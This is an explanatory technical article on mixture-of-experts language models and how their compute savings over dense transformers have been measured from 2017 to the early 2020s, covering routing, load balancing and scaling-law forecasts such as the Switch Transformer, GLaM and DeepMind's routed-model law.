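# Mixture-of-experts language models and the growth of their compute efficiency, 2017–2026

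## How a mixture-of-experts model saves compute, and how the saving is measured

A mixture-of-experts (MoE) language model is a neural network that stores many more parameters than it uses on any one token (a word or a fragment of one). Parameters, also called weights, are the numbers that training adjusts. An ordinary, or dense, model uses all of its parameters on every token, so doubling its size roughly doubles the computation per token. An MoE model can grow without a proportional increase in computation per token. DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model from the end of 2024, has 671 billion parameters and uses 37 billion of them per token. The machine-learning author Raschka lists GPT-OSS, GLM-5 and Mistral 3 Large among other recent models with the same basic design.

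An MoE model can match a dense model's quality with a fraction of the training computation, and engineers have been trying to reduce that fraction since 2017. Continued gains after nearly a decade would count against the view that researchers have already found most of the worthwhile architectural improvements and that progress now comes mainly from larger budgets.

### From one feed-forward block to many

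Nearly all current language models are transformers. A transformer is a stack of similar layers, and each token passes through the stack as a vector, a list of numbers of fixed length. Every layer has two parts. Attention brings information from other tokens into each token's vector. The feed-forward block then transforms each vector on its own, without looking at its neighbours. Leaving out some constants, *cMoLLM at Scale* (2026) gives the block as

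FFN(x) = W₂ σ(W₁x)

The matrix W₁ maps the vector x to a longer vector, whose length is called the "hidden width" and is by convention four times that of x. The function σ then applies a nonlinear change, in the simplest case by setting negative numbers to zero, and W₂ maps the result back to the original length. Without σ, the two multiplications would be equivalent to multiplying by a single matrix.

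An MoE layer replaces this block with many parallel networks of the same form, each with its own weights. Researchers call these networks experts, although nobody assigns them subjects. A token goes through the layer in four steps.

1. The router, a small matrix R with one row per expert, multiplies the token's vector and produces one score per expert: s = Rx.
2. The layer keeps the k highest scores and discards the rest. This is top-k routing.
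3. The k chosen experts each process x. The others do nothing.
4. The layer turns the k scores into positive shares that add up to one, and sums the experts' outputs in those proportions.

In symbols, with fᵢ for the i-th expert and both sums running over the k chosen experts only:

y = Σ pᵢ fᵢ(x), where pᵢ = exp(sᵢ) / Σ exp(sⱼ)

*When Are Experts Misrouted?* (2026) describes a single linear router of this kind as standard in current open-weight MoE models. *Route Experts by Sequence, not by Token* (2025) instead applies the exponential formula to all the experts before choosing among them, rather than only to the chosen experts afterward. Sarkar, Tang and Zha (2026), in *Compute-Optimal Is Not Cluster-Optimal*, score each expert independently on a scale from zero to one. These choices barely change the compute required, but they affect learning, because training corrects the router through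 the shares pᵢ. With k = 1 and the formula above, the single share always equals one, so the router gets no correction.

Many recent designs also include a shared expert, which processes every token whatever the router's scores. Its output simply joins the sum.

### A worked example

This example uses invented round numbers. Tokens are vectors of length 1,000. The dense feed-forward block has a hidden width of 4,000, so its two matrices hold 4 million weights each. The MoE layer has 64 experts, each with a hidden width of 1,000 and therefore 2 million weights. The router picks 4 experts for each token. Each weight in use requires one multiplication and one addition per token, or two floating-point operations (FLOPs).

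| | Dense block | MoE layer |
|---|---|---|
| Networks stored | 1 | 64 |
| Networks used per token | 1 | 4 |
| Activation ratio | 100% | 6.25% |
| Total feed-forward weights | 8 million | 128 million |
| Active feed-forward weights | 8 million | 8 million |
| Router weights | none | 64,000 |
| FLOPs per token, forward pass | 16 million | about 16.1 million |

The MoE layer stores sixteen times as many feed-forward weights as the dense layer but does less than 1 percent more arithmetic. The attention weights are the same in both models. If there are 4 million of them per layer and each model has 25 layers, the dense model has 300 million parameters, and the MoE model has 3.3 billion, of which 300 million are active.

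Training costs about three times as much per token as the forward pass alone, since the computer must also work out how to change each weight. That gives the usual approximation, which Sarkar and colleagues also use: training compute equals 6 × active parameters × tokens. On 6 billion tokens, either model in the example costs about 1.1 × 10¹⁹ FLOPs. A dense model with 3.3 billion parameters would cost eleven times as much. (The approximation leaves out the part of attention whose cost grows with the length of the text.)

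Papers can describe the same layer with different numbers. Its activation ratio, experts used divided by experts available, is 6.25 percent, the same as in Qwen3-30B-A3B, which uses 8 of 128 experts. But 9 percent of the whole model's parameters are active, because attention is always active. Sarkar and colleagues would therefore put its "sparsity", the inactive share of all parameters, at 0.91. Definitions of expert granularity, which measures how finely the feed-forward capacity is divided, vary even more. Sarkar and colleagues divide the dense block's hidden width by the expert's, which gives 4 here. *Towards Greater Leverage* (Tian, Chen and colleagues, 2025) divides twice the vector length by the expert's hidden width, which would give 2. *Slicing and Dicing* (Li, Rothermel and colleagues, 2026) inverts Sarkar and colleagues' ratio, which would give ¼.

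Mixture-of-experts models benefit from their extra stored weights, rather than from being split into small networks that train in parallel. Li, Rothermel and colleagues tested this as part of a study of more than 2,000 training runs. They split dense blocks into two, four or eight pieces and kept every piece active, so that neither the number of weights nor the computation changed. Quality got worse. When they added inactive experts instead, quality kept improving up to the largest models they tried, which stored 128 times as many feed-forward weights as they used. The router lets a model store these extra weights without a matching increase in computation.

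### Why the load needs balancing

Routers without some countermeasure usually end up sending tokens to a small subset of the experts, as Li, Rothermel and colleagues note. This happens because only the experts chosen for a token learn from it. An expert that starts slightly ahead gets more tokens, improves faster and then gets still more. The weights of the remaining experts take up memory but contribute nothing.

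Large MoE models also lose time because their experts are spread over many chips, and the other chips must wait for any chip that holds a popular expert. Engineers can cap the number of tokens each expert processes, commonly at twice an even share. But at that cap, at least half the reserved capacity goes unused, and tokens above the cap may skip the layer.

The classic remedy is to add a penalty to the training objective. For E experts, the penalty is E × Σ fᵢPᵢ, where fᵢ is here the fraction of tokens that expert i receives and Pᵢ is the average probability that the router gives it. With one expert per token and 64 experts in perfect balance, the penalty is 1. If the router sends every token to the same expert with probability 1, the penalty is 64. It needs careful weighting because a strong penalty pushes tokens towards experts that suit them less well. A newer method adds a small bias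 to each expert's score and adjusts it slightly after every training step, according to how busy the expert has been.

### Reading the saving off two curves

Researchers usually judge a language model during training by its loss, which is the average, over many tokens, of the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to the token that came next. A lower loss is better. Even an ideal model would have some loss, because text is not fully predictable, and the amount by which a model's loss exceeds that minimum is the reducible loss.

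Suppose a laboratory trains dense models at a series of budgets. At each budget it picks the split between model size and number of tokens that gives the lowest loss, which makes the runs compute-optimal. Plotted against training compute, the losses form a falling curve. The laboratory does the same with an MoE design and gets a second, lower curve. Now draw a horizontal line at some loss and see where it crosses each curve. The ratio of the two budgets is the compute multiplier:

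compute multiplier = C(dense) / C(MoE), at equal loss

If the dense design needs 3 × 10²¹ FLOPs and the MoE design needs 10²¹, the multiplier is 3. Tian and colleagues call this multiplier "efficiency leverage". *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues, 2025) uses the older name, "compute-equivalent gain".

The compute multiplier is hard to measure precisely because loss falls slowly as compute grows. For small modern transformers, Gundlach and colleagues found that reducible loss falls as compute to the power −0.093, so doubling the compute removes only about 6 percent of it. Conversely, a 1 percent error in the reducible loss shifts the multiplier by about 11 percent. A badly chosen learning rate for one model can therefore easily create an apparent gain or hide a real one. Tian and colleagues searched for good settings before comparing the designs,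 and found that at large budgets MoE models do best with larger batches and slightly lower learning rates than dense models. Using the dense model's settings for both designs therefore understates how well the MoE model can perform.

### What the multiplier depends on

Even with perfect tuning, an architecture's multiplier varies, most obviously with the baseline. Gundlach and colleagues consider a sequence of MoE transformers trained on ever larger budgets. The multiplier of these models grows by about 63 percent a year when measured against LSTMs, the recurrent networks that transformers displaced, but does not grow when measured against dense transformers. The lack of growth results partly from an assumption, since Gundlach and colleagues took a constant factor of 2 for MoE from earlier literature and did not test it. Still, models can improve quickly relative to an old design without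 improving relative to a current one.

The result can also depend heavily on what the comparison holds equal. *Equifinality in Mixture of Experts* (2026) reports a perplexity of 33.93 for a small MoE model with 85 million parameters (perplexity is the exponential of the loss, so lower is better). A dense model with the same computation per token scored slightly worse, at 34.49. A dense model with the same total parameters scored much better, at 29.36, but used about 93 times as much feed-forward computation. Both comparisons are correct, but the MoE model's narrow win doesn't deserve much weight, because matching the computation left the dense model with a hidden width of just 12, which nobody would choose in practice.

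Comparing models with equal total parameters is natural when memory is limited, but it makes the saving smaller. Li, Xuyang and colleagues (2025), in *Mixture-of-Experts Can Surpass Dense LLMs Under Strictly Equal Resource*, compared models of about 2 billion total parameters. Their best MoE model, with about 20 percent of its parameters active, beat a dense model trained with the same compute and fell a little short of one trained with 1.8 times as much, so the multiplier was between 1 and 1.8. Because it used less compute per token, the MoE model also trained on 4.6 times as many tokens as the dense model with the same compute.

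MoE models need more training text than dense models, which is a recurring difficulty. Fits by Tian and colleagues suggest that a budget of 10²⁰ FLOPs is best spent on about 22 billion tokens for a dense model and 34 billion for an MoE model. If both train on the same fixed dataset, the MoE model is likely to stop too early. In experiments by Li, Rothermel and colleagues, MoE models with 10 or 20 million active parameters did worse than dense ones in every configuration. When the 10-million models got 20 times as much text and the 20-million models got 5 times as much, they behaved much like the 50-million-parameter models, where MoE often does better than dense.

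A laboratory pays for chip time rather than FLOPs, and chips spend part of each hour moving data or waiting. Sarkar and colleagues found that at equal FLOPs, the sparsest model in their range always had the lowest predicted loss. When they instead fixed the hardware and time at four machines for five days, very sparse models made less productive use of the chips. The best design was then a moderately sparse one, with a predicted loss 0.031 below that of the sparsest.

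People in industry often think of the multiplier in terms of money. In *On DeepSeek and Export Controls*, Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, describes a "2x" innovation as one that achieves for $5 million a result that used to cost $10 million. He adds that laboratories regularly find multipliers of about 1.2, sometimes 2, and occasionally 10. Such figures may include savings from better use of hardware, which a count of FLOPs would miss, so they aren't interchangeable with the multipliers in research papers.

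### Constant gains and growing gains

The multiplier can also depend on the loss at which it is measured. If the two curves are parallel on a logarithmic scale, the horizontal gap between them is the same everywhere and one number describes it, but if their slopes differ, the gap changes with scale. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* distinguishes a parallel shift of the line from a change in its steepness.

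LSTMs and transformers are the best-documented case of different slopes. Gundlach and colleagues found that the transformer needed 7.9 times less compute than the LSTM to reach a loss of 3.4, and 29 times less to reach a loss of 2.5, which takes larger training runs. Because the gain depends on scale, a single multiplier describes it at only one scale.

A little algebra shows how sensitive this is. Let the reducible loss of the dense design be A × C^(−a), and that of the MoE design B × C^(−b). At an MoE training budget of C, the multiplier is

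(A/B)^(1/a) × C^(b/a − 1)

With equal exponents the second factor is 1 and the gain stays constant. If a is 0.100 and b is 0.105, a difference that would be hard to see on a graph, the multiplier grows by 12 percent with each tenfold increase in compute. An unchanged design that saves a factor of 3 at 10²⁰ FLOPs would then save a factor of 5.3 at 10²⁵.

Researchers disagree about whether the compute gain from MoE models is constant or grows with scale. *Generalization and Scaling Laws for Mixture-of-Experts Transformers* (2026) presents a theory in which MoE models keep the dense model's exponents, measured against active parameters, so that adding experts mainly changes the constants. The gain would then be roughly constant. Tian and colleagues trained over 300 models and found instead that the multiplier rises with the compute budget, to more than 7 at 10²² FLOPs for one sparse design.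 The research organisation Forethought agrees with them. Its *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* argues that the constant factor of 2 in Gundlach and colleagues' accounts is probably too low, and that the factor grows with scale. The trained models seem better evidence than the theory, though the experiments used to fit the trend stopped at 3 × 10²⁰ FLOPs.

### Three meanings of "levelling off"

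Someone who says that the gains from MoE have levelled off could mean any of three things.

The claim might be about sparsity, meaning that each further cut in the activation ratio helps less than the one before. Tian and colleagues found such diminishing benefits, although the lowest ratio they tried, 0.8 percent, still gave the lowest loss. One can test the claim by varying the number of experts while keeping the rest of the design fixed.

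Or it might be about invention. Here the worry is that new kinds of expert, router or layer improve on the previous generation by less than earlier inventions did. The test is to train an old and a new MoE design with the same compute. A dense model is no help, because a newer design will usually beat it by a wide margin even if all the advantage dates from years ago. Li, Rothermel and colleagues offer some support for the pessimists. In their runs, mixing experts of different sizes brought no gain, and adding a shared expert never helped and often hurt. (Tian and colleagues, with a different setup, found one small shared expert slightly better than none.)

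Finally, the claim might be that the lead of mixture-of-experts models over dense models shrinks as training runs grow. In the formula above, b would then be smaller than a. This was the prediction of an influential 2022 forecast, based on experiments with a fixed dataset.

If the multiplier rises with compute, a laboratory that trains a 2021 design with a hundred times the compute will report a larger saving than earlier laboratories did, so reported savings can rise from year to year without any new research. Judging whether architecture research is running dry therefore depends mainly on comparing older and newer designs at the same compute.

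Some evidence supports that view. Gundlach and colleagues took a modern dense transformer and undid four standard refinements made since 2017, including changes to its activation function and its way of encoding word order. The savings measured for each refinement separately multiply to a factor of 3.55, but the four together saved only a factor of 1.33. If later architectural work has mostly been like this, the returns to further research look poor, which also matters for forecasts of how fast AI could improve if AI systems took over the research. However, Gundlach and colleagues did not test mixture-of-experts.

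## 2017–2021: GShard, Switch Transformer and the first large savings

The mixture of experts is decades older than large language models. Jacobs, Jordan and colleagues (1991), in *Adaptive Mixtures of Local Experts*, trained separate networks that each learned to handle part of the training cases. When trained to tell vowels apart, the networks divided the task so that each had a very simple job. In that work, the mixture was the entire model. Shazeer, Mirhoseini and colleagues (2017), in *Outrageously Large Neural Networks*, made it a layer inside a larger network and had a router pick only a few experts, so the computation per token hardly depended on the total number of experts. They placed this layer between two LSTM layers, as the transformer was not published until some months later.

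On a standard benchmark of news text, an MoE model with 4.3 billion parameters slightly beat the best published LSTM (a perplexity of 34.1 against 34.7) with 6 percent of the arithmetic per word. It used about one-eighth of the chip time, training for 15 hours on 16 graphics processors instead of 59 hours on 32. The arithmetic count left out the model's large output layer, and the processors also ran less efficiently on the MoE model. On a bigger corpus of 100 billion words, Shazeer and colleagues added experts while keeping the computation per word constant. Quality improved up to 65,536 experts, where perplexity was 39 percent below that of an LSTM using the same computation. Quality fell at 131,072 experts, "possibly a result of too much sparsity".

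### Experts on two thousand processor cores

In *GShard*, Lepikhin, Lee and colleagues (2020) at Google built MoE transformers for machine translation. Their software, also called GShard, splits a model's large arrays over many chips and compiles a single program for all of them. In the translation models, MoE layers replaced every second feed-forward block, and the router chose two experts per token. Each core of Google's TPU machine-learning chips stored one expert from every MoE layer and a full copy of the rest of the model, so a token usually had to travel to two other cores and back in every MoE layer.

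This traffic took up 16 percent of the combined running time of an MoE layer and the ordinary layer next to it with 128 experts on 128 cores, and 36 percent with 2,048 of each. The share rose because the chips formed a flat grid, and the average distance across a grid grows with the square root of the number of chips.

The compiler also needed the size of every array before the program started, but the number of tokens the router would send to each expert couldn't be known in advance. Lepikhin and colleagues therefore gave each expert a fixed capacity of 2N/E tokens, for N tokens and E experts. This left no spare capacity if every token used both of its experts, so the layer sometimes skipped the second one at random. If the second expert's weight in the sum was 0.1, for example, the token went there with a probability of 0.2. If both experts were full, the token skipped the layer altogether.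 Engineers call this token dropping, but the token continues with its vector unchanged, because Transformer layers add their output to their input.

The largest model with results reported in the GShard paper had 600 billion parameters, with 2,048 experts in each MoE layer. It translated from 100 languages into English. It trained for four days on 2,048 cores, or 22 core-years, and averaged 44.3 on BLEU, a score out of 100 for overlap with human translations. The best dense model, with 2.3 billion parameters, scored 36.9 after 235 core-years.

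The 600-billion-parameter model translated better than the dense model with about a tenth of the chip time, but the difference in arithmetic was much smaller. *GLaM* (Du, Huang and colleagues, 2021) puts the larger model's active parameters at 1.5 billion, which means the dense model did only about one and a half times as much arithmetic per token. Both models trained on roughly a trillion tokens, so most of the tenfold gap in chip time must have come from how well each model kept its chips busy. The dense model's 96 layers were spread over the cores in sequence, and cores arranged this way often wait for one another. The smallest MoE model scored 36.7 after 1.9 core-years, less than a hundredth of the dense model's chip time, but none of the better-controlled comparisons of the following year found a saving nearly that large.

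Adding experts already brought diminishing returns. In models with 12 layers, going from 128 experts to 512 raised the average BLEU score by 3.3 points, and going from 512 to 2,048 raised it by another 1.3. Models with 36 layers needed 321 billion tokens to reach the same training loss with 128 experts, 66 billion with 512, and 82 billion with 2,048, although the 2,048-expert model trained with batches four times as large.

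### One expert per token

Shazeer and colleagues had assumed that a router must compare at least two experts to learn. Fedus, Zoph and Shazeer (2021), in *Switch Transformers*, found that sending each token to one expert was enough. The Switch router computes a probability for every expert before it picks the highest, so the chosen expert's probability can be below one even though no other expert is used. The layer multiplies that expert's output by its probability, say 0.7, which training can raise or lower.

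Capacity now had an explicit setting, the capacity factor:

expert capacity = (tokens in the batch / number of experts) × capacity factor

With 4,096 tokens and 128 experts, an even split gives each expert 32 tokens, and a capacity factor of 1.25 raises the limit to 40. If 50 tokens choose the same expert, 10 of them skip the layer. If 20 choose it, the chip still does the arithmetic for 40, half of it on padding. In the Switch runs, typically fewer than 1 percent of tokens skipped a layer. Sending those tokens to their second-choice expert did not improve results.

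Fedus and colleagues compared Switch Transformer with the older top-2 routing, using 128 experts and the same 32 TPU cores for both. This is one of the few early tests of one MoE design against another on equal hardware. At a capacity factor of 2, the top-2 model reached a loss of 1.50 sooner, in 68.7 hours against 72.8 for Switch. At a factor of 1, Switch took 62.8 hours and top-2 took 80.1. With each design at its best setting, Switch saved about 9 percent of the time, a modest gain. T5-Large, a dense model, needed 131 hours to reach the same loss, so the older MoE design already provided most of the saving.

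### Keeping the router balanced and the training stable

Shazeer and colleagues found in one experiment that, without a balancing penalty, the busiest expert received 18 times the average load and perplexity was 39.8, compared with about 35.6 with balancing. They added two penalties to the training objective, one for experts contributing unequal shares of the output and one for experts receiving unequal numbers of tokens. Later designs merged the two into a single penalty, E × Σ fᵢPᵢ, also called the auxiliary loss, which Fedus and colleagues multiplied by a small weight α.

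Training acts through Pᵢ, the router's average probability for an expert, because the expert's share of the tokens, fᵢ, is based on a count that usually stays the same when the router's weights change slightly. The sum multiplies each Pᵢ by fᵢ, so the downward pressure is strongest on the busiest experts.

Suppose four experts receive 40, 30, 20 and 10 percent of the tokens, with matching average probabilities. The sum is then 0.30. With α at 0.01, the value Fedus and colleagues used, the auxiliary loss is 0.012, compared with 0.010 in perfect balance. Next to a main loss of around 1.5 that is a very gentle push. They tried values of α from 0.1 down to 0.00001 and found that 0.01 balanced the experts quickly without disturbing the rest of training. (Some designs since 2024 do without the penalty.)

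Large MoE models also tended to diverge, meaning that their loss would suddenly rise sharply during training. Lepikhin and colleagues trained a model with a trillion parameters but did not report its results because of numerical problems. One cause of divergence was bfloat16, a 16-bit number format that is fast but imprecise. The router is especially sensitive to this imprecision because it computes exponentials, which magnify rounding errors. Fedus and colleagues ran the router's internal calculations in 32 bits and everything else in 16. In a test with 32 experts, pure 16-bit training diverged, while the mixed version matched the quality of full 32-bit training and ran 20 percent faster.

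The Switch Transformer team also started training from smaller random weights, with a tenth of the usual variance. Across three runs, this lowered the average loss early in training from 3.60 to 2.72 and its standard deviation from 0.68 to 0.01. Even with both measures, Switch-XXL, the model that used the most computation per token in the family, was still sometimes unstable, and the team stopped training it before the planned million steps.

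### The baselines behind the sevenfold speed-up

The best-known result from this period is that a Switch model trained seven times as fast as a dense one. The dense models were Google's T5 family, which learn by filling in missing pieces of text. Fedus and colleagues reported these speed-ups to equal quality:

| Switch model | Dense baseline | Measure | Speed-up |
|---|---|---|---|
| Switch-Base, 64 experts | T5-Base, 223 million parameters | Training steps | 7.5 |
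| Switch-Base, 64 experts | T5-Base, 223 million parameters | Hours on 32 TPU cores | about 7 |
| Switch-Base | T5-Large, 739 million parameters | Hours | 2.5 |
| Switch-C, 2,048 experts | T5-XXL, 11 billion parameters | Time, with the same compute budget | 4 |

Switch-Base and T5-Base do the same arithmetic per token, so 7.5 times fewer steps means 7.5 times fewer FLOPs, and the saving in wall-clock time was nearly as large. But T5-Base is a weak baseline, because it took 450,000 steps to reach the loss that Switch-Base reached in 60,000, and by then it was improving very slowly. A laboratory that wanted that loss from a dense model would train a larger one for a shorter time. The speed-up over T5-Large, which is closer to what such a laboratory would choose, was 2.5 times. A strict compute multiplier requires a comparison with the dense model that reaches each loss with the least compute,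 and Fedus and colleagues did not search for that model.

Training time can also understate the saving in compute. T5-Large does about 3.5 times as much arithmetic per token as Switch-Base, yet Switch-Base needed fewer training steps to match it. Switch-Base therefore reduced FLOPs by a factor of more than 3.5, but routing and communication between chips offset some of the time this saved.

In the Switch Transformer paper, the saving over the dense model T5-XXL ranges from about twofold to fourteenfold, depending on the model and on whether FLOPs or time is measured. Switch-C reached almost exactly the same loss in 250,000 steps as T5-XXL did in 500,000, with about a seventh of the arithmetic per sequence. Assuming equal batch sizes, that is a fourteenfold saving in FLOPs, while the reported saving in time was fourfold. Switch-XXL does as much arithmetic per token as T5-XXL and reached that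 loss in slightly under half the steps, so its saving in FLOPs was just over twofold.

The figure of 14 probably overstates Switch-C's efficiency, because models with similar loss were not equally useful. On SQuAD, a reading comprehension test, Switch-C scored 87.7 after further training on the task, while Switch-XXL, with a similar loss, scored 89.6. Fedus and colleagues found more generally that, for their largest models, low loss led to good results more reliably on knowledge questions than on reasoning questions.

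### GLaM, GPT-3 and the energy bill

GLaM, which Google presented at the end of 2021, applied the design to a model like GPT-3, which predicts the next token and can attempt a new task from a few examples in its prompt. GLaM has 1.2 trillion parameters, of which 96.6 billion are active, and uses two of 64 experts in every second layer. Du and colleagues compared it with GPT-3, OpenAI's dense model with 175 billion parameters. GLaM needed 180 billion FLOPs to process a token at inference (use after training), about half of GPT-3's 350 billion. Its average score over 29 language tasks was higher, at 62.7 against 56.9 without examples in the prompt and 68.1 against 65.2 with several. Training it took 456 megawatt-hours, roughly a third of GPT-3's 1,287.

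The energy figure is poor evidence of the architecture's efficiency. At six FLOPs per active parameter per token, training GPT-3 on 300 billion tokens comes to about 3.2 × 10²³ FLOPs, and training GLaM on 600 billion tokens comes to slightly more, about 3.5 × 10²³. GLaM used less energy because newer chips and better software cut the energy per operation to about a third. Du and colleagues credit both, along with the MoE design.

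A fairer comparison uses an earlier stage of the same run. After 280 billion tokens, GLaM already matched or beat GPT-3's average scores, and its training had used 213 megawatt-hours, a sixth of the energy used to train GPT-3. Doing less arithmetic accounted for a factor of about 2 in that saving, and hardware and software for a factor of about 3. Even the factor of 2 may be partly due to data, since GLaM had its own carefully filtered training text, and filtering web pages clearly improved a smaller GLaM model.

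Du and colleagues also trained dense models on GLaM's data, so differences in training data can't explain the results of this comparison. The MoE models did better for similar computation per token. On language-understanding tasks, however, they were about level with the dense models at small sizes and did better only at larger ones.

### From thousands of experts back to 64

GLaM had far fewer experts per layer than GShard's largest model or Switch-C:

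| Model | Year | Experts per MoE layer | Used per token | Activation ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best large-corpus model of Shazeer and colleagues | 2017 | 65,536 | 4 | 0.006% |
| GShard, 600 billion parameters | 2020 | 2,048 | 2 | 0.1% |
| Switch-C | 2021 | 2,048 | 1 | 0.05% |
| Switch-XXL | 2021 | 64 | 1 | 1.6% |
| GLaM | 2021 | 64 | 2 | 3.1% |

Switch-C's activation ratio is lower than that of most 2026 models, and less than a hundredth of the 6.25 percent in Qwen3-30B-A3B. The number of experts has fallen since 2017, but it is a poor measure of progress, because experts are easy to add and what each one contributes depends on its size, the computation around it and the amount of training text. In the Switch-Base family, going from 128 to 256 experts doubled the stored weights from 7.4 to 14.7 billion but lowered the loss by only 0.005, out of a total improvement of 0.209 over the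 dense model.

### A saving that narrowed with scale

The closest thing to a proper compute multiplier in these years came from Meta. In *Efficient Large Scale Language Modeling with Mixtures of Experts* (2021), Artetxe, Bhosale and colleagues trained six dense models with 125 million to 13 billion parameters and four MoE models with 15 billion to 1.1 trillion, all on 300 billion tokens of the same text. The MoE models used two of 512 experts in every second layer. For each level of performance, they interpolated between the models to estimate how much compute dense and MoE models needed, then divided one figure by the other.

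On text from the same sources as the training data, the MoE models matched dense models with 8 to 16 times less compute. On the Pile, a collection from 22 varied sources, they needed 2 to 4 times less. That saving shrank as the models grew, from a factor of about 4 against dense models trained with 2 to 6 × 10²¹ FLOPs to about 2 at 3 × 10²². The advantage also varied with the kind of text, and on mathematics problems the largest MoE model barely beat its dense counterpart, with a perplexity of 7.63 against 7.66.

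The MoE models did badly when fine-tuned on particular tasks. On HellaSwag, a test of common sense, an MoE model with 207 billion parameters fell from 70.5 percent to 42.2 after fine-tuning, while a dense model with 2.7 billion rose from 65.9 to 90.0. The training recipe may partly explain this, because Artetxe and colleagues fine-tuned both kinds of model in the same way. Fedus and colleagues had got good results on most of their tasks by randomly switching off a larger part of each expert during fine-tuning, which keeps a model with many weights from memorising a small dataset.

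The training set-up may also partly explain the narrowing of the MoE lead. Every model trained on 300 billion tokens, which is about 230 tokens per parameter for a dense model with 1.3 billion parameters and 23 for one with 13 billion. Later fits by Tian and colleagues imply that about 30 is efficient for a dense model at 10²⁰ FLOPs. The smaller dense models therefore trained for much longer than was efficient, which made them easy to beat, while the largest was close to the efficient ratio. MoE models need more text than dense ones, and the largest MoE models had too little. This explanation fits the results of Du and colleagues, who trained on up to 630 billion tokens and saw the MoE lead widen as training went on.

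Artetxe and colleagues acknowledged that they had copied their training settings from GPT-3, a dense model, and had never varied the number of experts. But the falling curve was the best evidence available at the time, and early in 2022 an influential forecast projected that the advantage of MoE models would disappear altogether.

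## 2022–early 2024: A forecast that the advantage would vanish, and its reversal

For *Unified Scaling Laws for Routed Language Models*, Clark, de las Casas and colleagues at DeepMind (2022) trained 168 models and fitted one formula to the results. Extrapolated far beyond those models, the formula predicted that extra experts would stop lowering the loss at about 900 billion active parameters. Krajewski, Ludziejewski and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Laws for Fine-Grained Mixture of Experts*, found instead that the lead over dense models widens as compute grows. They attributed the forecast to two assumptions: that every model trains on the same amount of text, and that each expert is as large as the dense block it replaces.

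### One formula for 168 models

The DeepMind models had between 15 million and 1.3 billion active parameters, and the largest stored about 200 billion in total. Every second layer had up to 512 experts, of which each token used one. Clark and colleagues compared three ways of choosing that expert:

- S-BASE takes a learned router's scores and rescales them, in turn across tokens and across experts, until every expert has a nearly equal share of the batch.
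- HASH learns nothing. It divides the token's number in the vocabulary by the number of experts and uses the remainder.
- RL-R trains the router by reinforcement learning. The reward is the probability that the model gives to the correct next token.

All three beat dense models at every size they tried, even HASH, and S-BASE did best overall. With N for active parameters, E for the number of experts and logarithms to base ten, the fitted law is

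log L = a log N + b log E + c (log N)(log E) + d

For S-BASE, a is −0.082, b is −0.108, c is 0.009 and d is 1.104. The negative a and b mean that larger models and more experts both lower the loss L. The third term, the interaction, has the opposite sign. (The full law replaces E with an adjusted number, Ê, which allows for the overhead of having a router at all and can't rise above 314 for S-BASE however many experts the model has.)

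The shrinking gain is easiest to see after collecting the terms that contain E:

(b + c log N) log E

The bracket measures how much experts help. At 100 million active parameters it is −0.108 + 0.072 = −0.036, and at 10 billion it is −0.018. Each tenfold increase in size reduces the benefit by 0.009. Because the bracket is linear in log N, it reaches zero at log N = −b/c = 12, or a trillion parameters. Above that size, the law predicts that adding experts raises the loss.

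Clark and colleagues added the interaction term because their first law, which lacked it, missed some losses by more than 0.2 and predicted too low a loss for large models with many experts. They also fitted each model size separately and found that the benefit of experts declined with size over the range they trained. By those fits, 64 S-BASE experts lower the loss by about 14 percent in the smallest model and 8 percent in the largest.

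### Effective parameters and the cutoff

Clark and colleagues translated these losses into an effective parameter count, the size of the dense model that would reach the same loss. For S-BASE with 64 experts, their law gives

effective parameters / active parameters = 29^((0.108 − 0.009 log N) / 0.080)

The base is 29 rather than 64 because of the adjustments in Ê. Working this out at several sizes gives:

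| Active parameters | Effective parameters | Gain |
|---|---|---|
| 100 million | 460 million | 4.6 |
| 1 billion | 3.1 billion | 3.1 |
| 10 billion | 21 billion | 2.1 |
| 100 billion | 146 billion | 1.5 |
| 1 trillion | 1 trillion | 1.0 |

All the models trained on the same number of tokens, so the gain is also a ratio of training compute, though not between compute-optimal runs. The gain also varies with the kind of text. A model with 110 million active parameters and 32 experts performed as well as a dense model with 370 million parameters on text like its training data, 535 million on the Pile, and 284 million on LAMBADA, a test of predicting the last word of a passage.

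With unrounded coefficients, the S-BASE gain disappears at 937 billion active parameters. A model of that size with 64 experts in every second layer would have roughly 20 trillion parameters in total. The cutoffs for RL-R and HASH are much lower, at 85 and 83 billion active parameters. GLaM, with 96.6 billion, already exceeded both of those when the forecast appeared.

None of these cutoffs is very reliable. The largest model in the fit was about 700 times smaller than the S-BASE cutoff, and changing b from −0.108 to −0.098 would move the cutoff from a trillion parameters to under 80 billion. Clark and colleagues warned that small errors in b shift the cutoff by orders of magnitude, and they reported one extra RL-R model, with 7 billion active parameters and 64 experts, that still clearly beat its dense counterpart. They also presented the result as good news, since routing would "remain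 beneficial" up to sizes that nobody was close to training. Later writers treated it mainly as a prediction of decline.

### The same 130 billion tokens for every model

Every model in the main study trained on 130 billion tokens, regardless of size. The smallest model therefore saw about 8,000 tokens per parameter and the largest about 100. A model at the S-BASE cutoff would see only one token for every seven parameters, and no laboratory would train a model that large on so little data. Later in 2022, Hoffmann and colleagues, several of whom had also worked on the routing study, showed that a compute-optimal dense model needs more training tokens as it grows.

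A fixed amount of text hurts a large sparse model in two ways, because its experts split the tokens and each expert has more weights to train. With 512 experts and perfect balance, each expert is trained on about 250 million tokens. That is 120 tokens per weight in the 15-million-parameter model, where an expert has about 2 million weights, but fewer than 8 in the 1.3-billion-parameter model, where an expert has 34 million.

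The other effect is arithmetic. Part of any model's loss comes from having seen too little text, and enlarging the model without adding text can't remove that part. Suppose this keeps the loss above 1.5, and experts always cut the excess over 1.5 by a quarter. A small dense model with a loss of 3.1 improves to 2.7, or by 13 percent. A large one with a loss of 1.9 improves to 1.8, or by 5 percent. The experts remove the same share of the excess in both cases, but a law without such a floor shows a shrinking benefit, and if its straight line is extended far enough, it predicts that experts make the model worse. The law of Clark and colleagues has neither a floor nor a term for the amount of training text. The other four earlier MoE scaling laws compared in *Towards a Comprehensive Scaling Law of Mixture-of-Experts* (2025) all include the amount of text.

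In their appendix, they trained the 15-million-parameter models on four times as many tokens. The dense model improved by 0.05 and the one with 512 experts by 0.07, which hints that longer training would help the model with experts more. They expected the cutoff to rise with more tokens. Artetxe and colleagues, who had seen the lead narrow in 2021, had also trained all their models on the same number of tokens.

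### Better routing, steadier training and no dropped tokens

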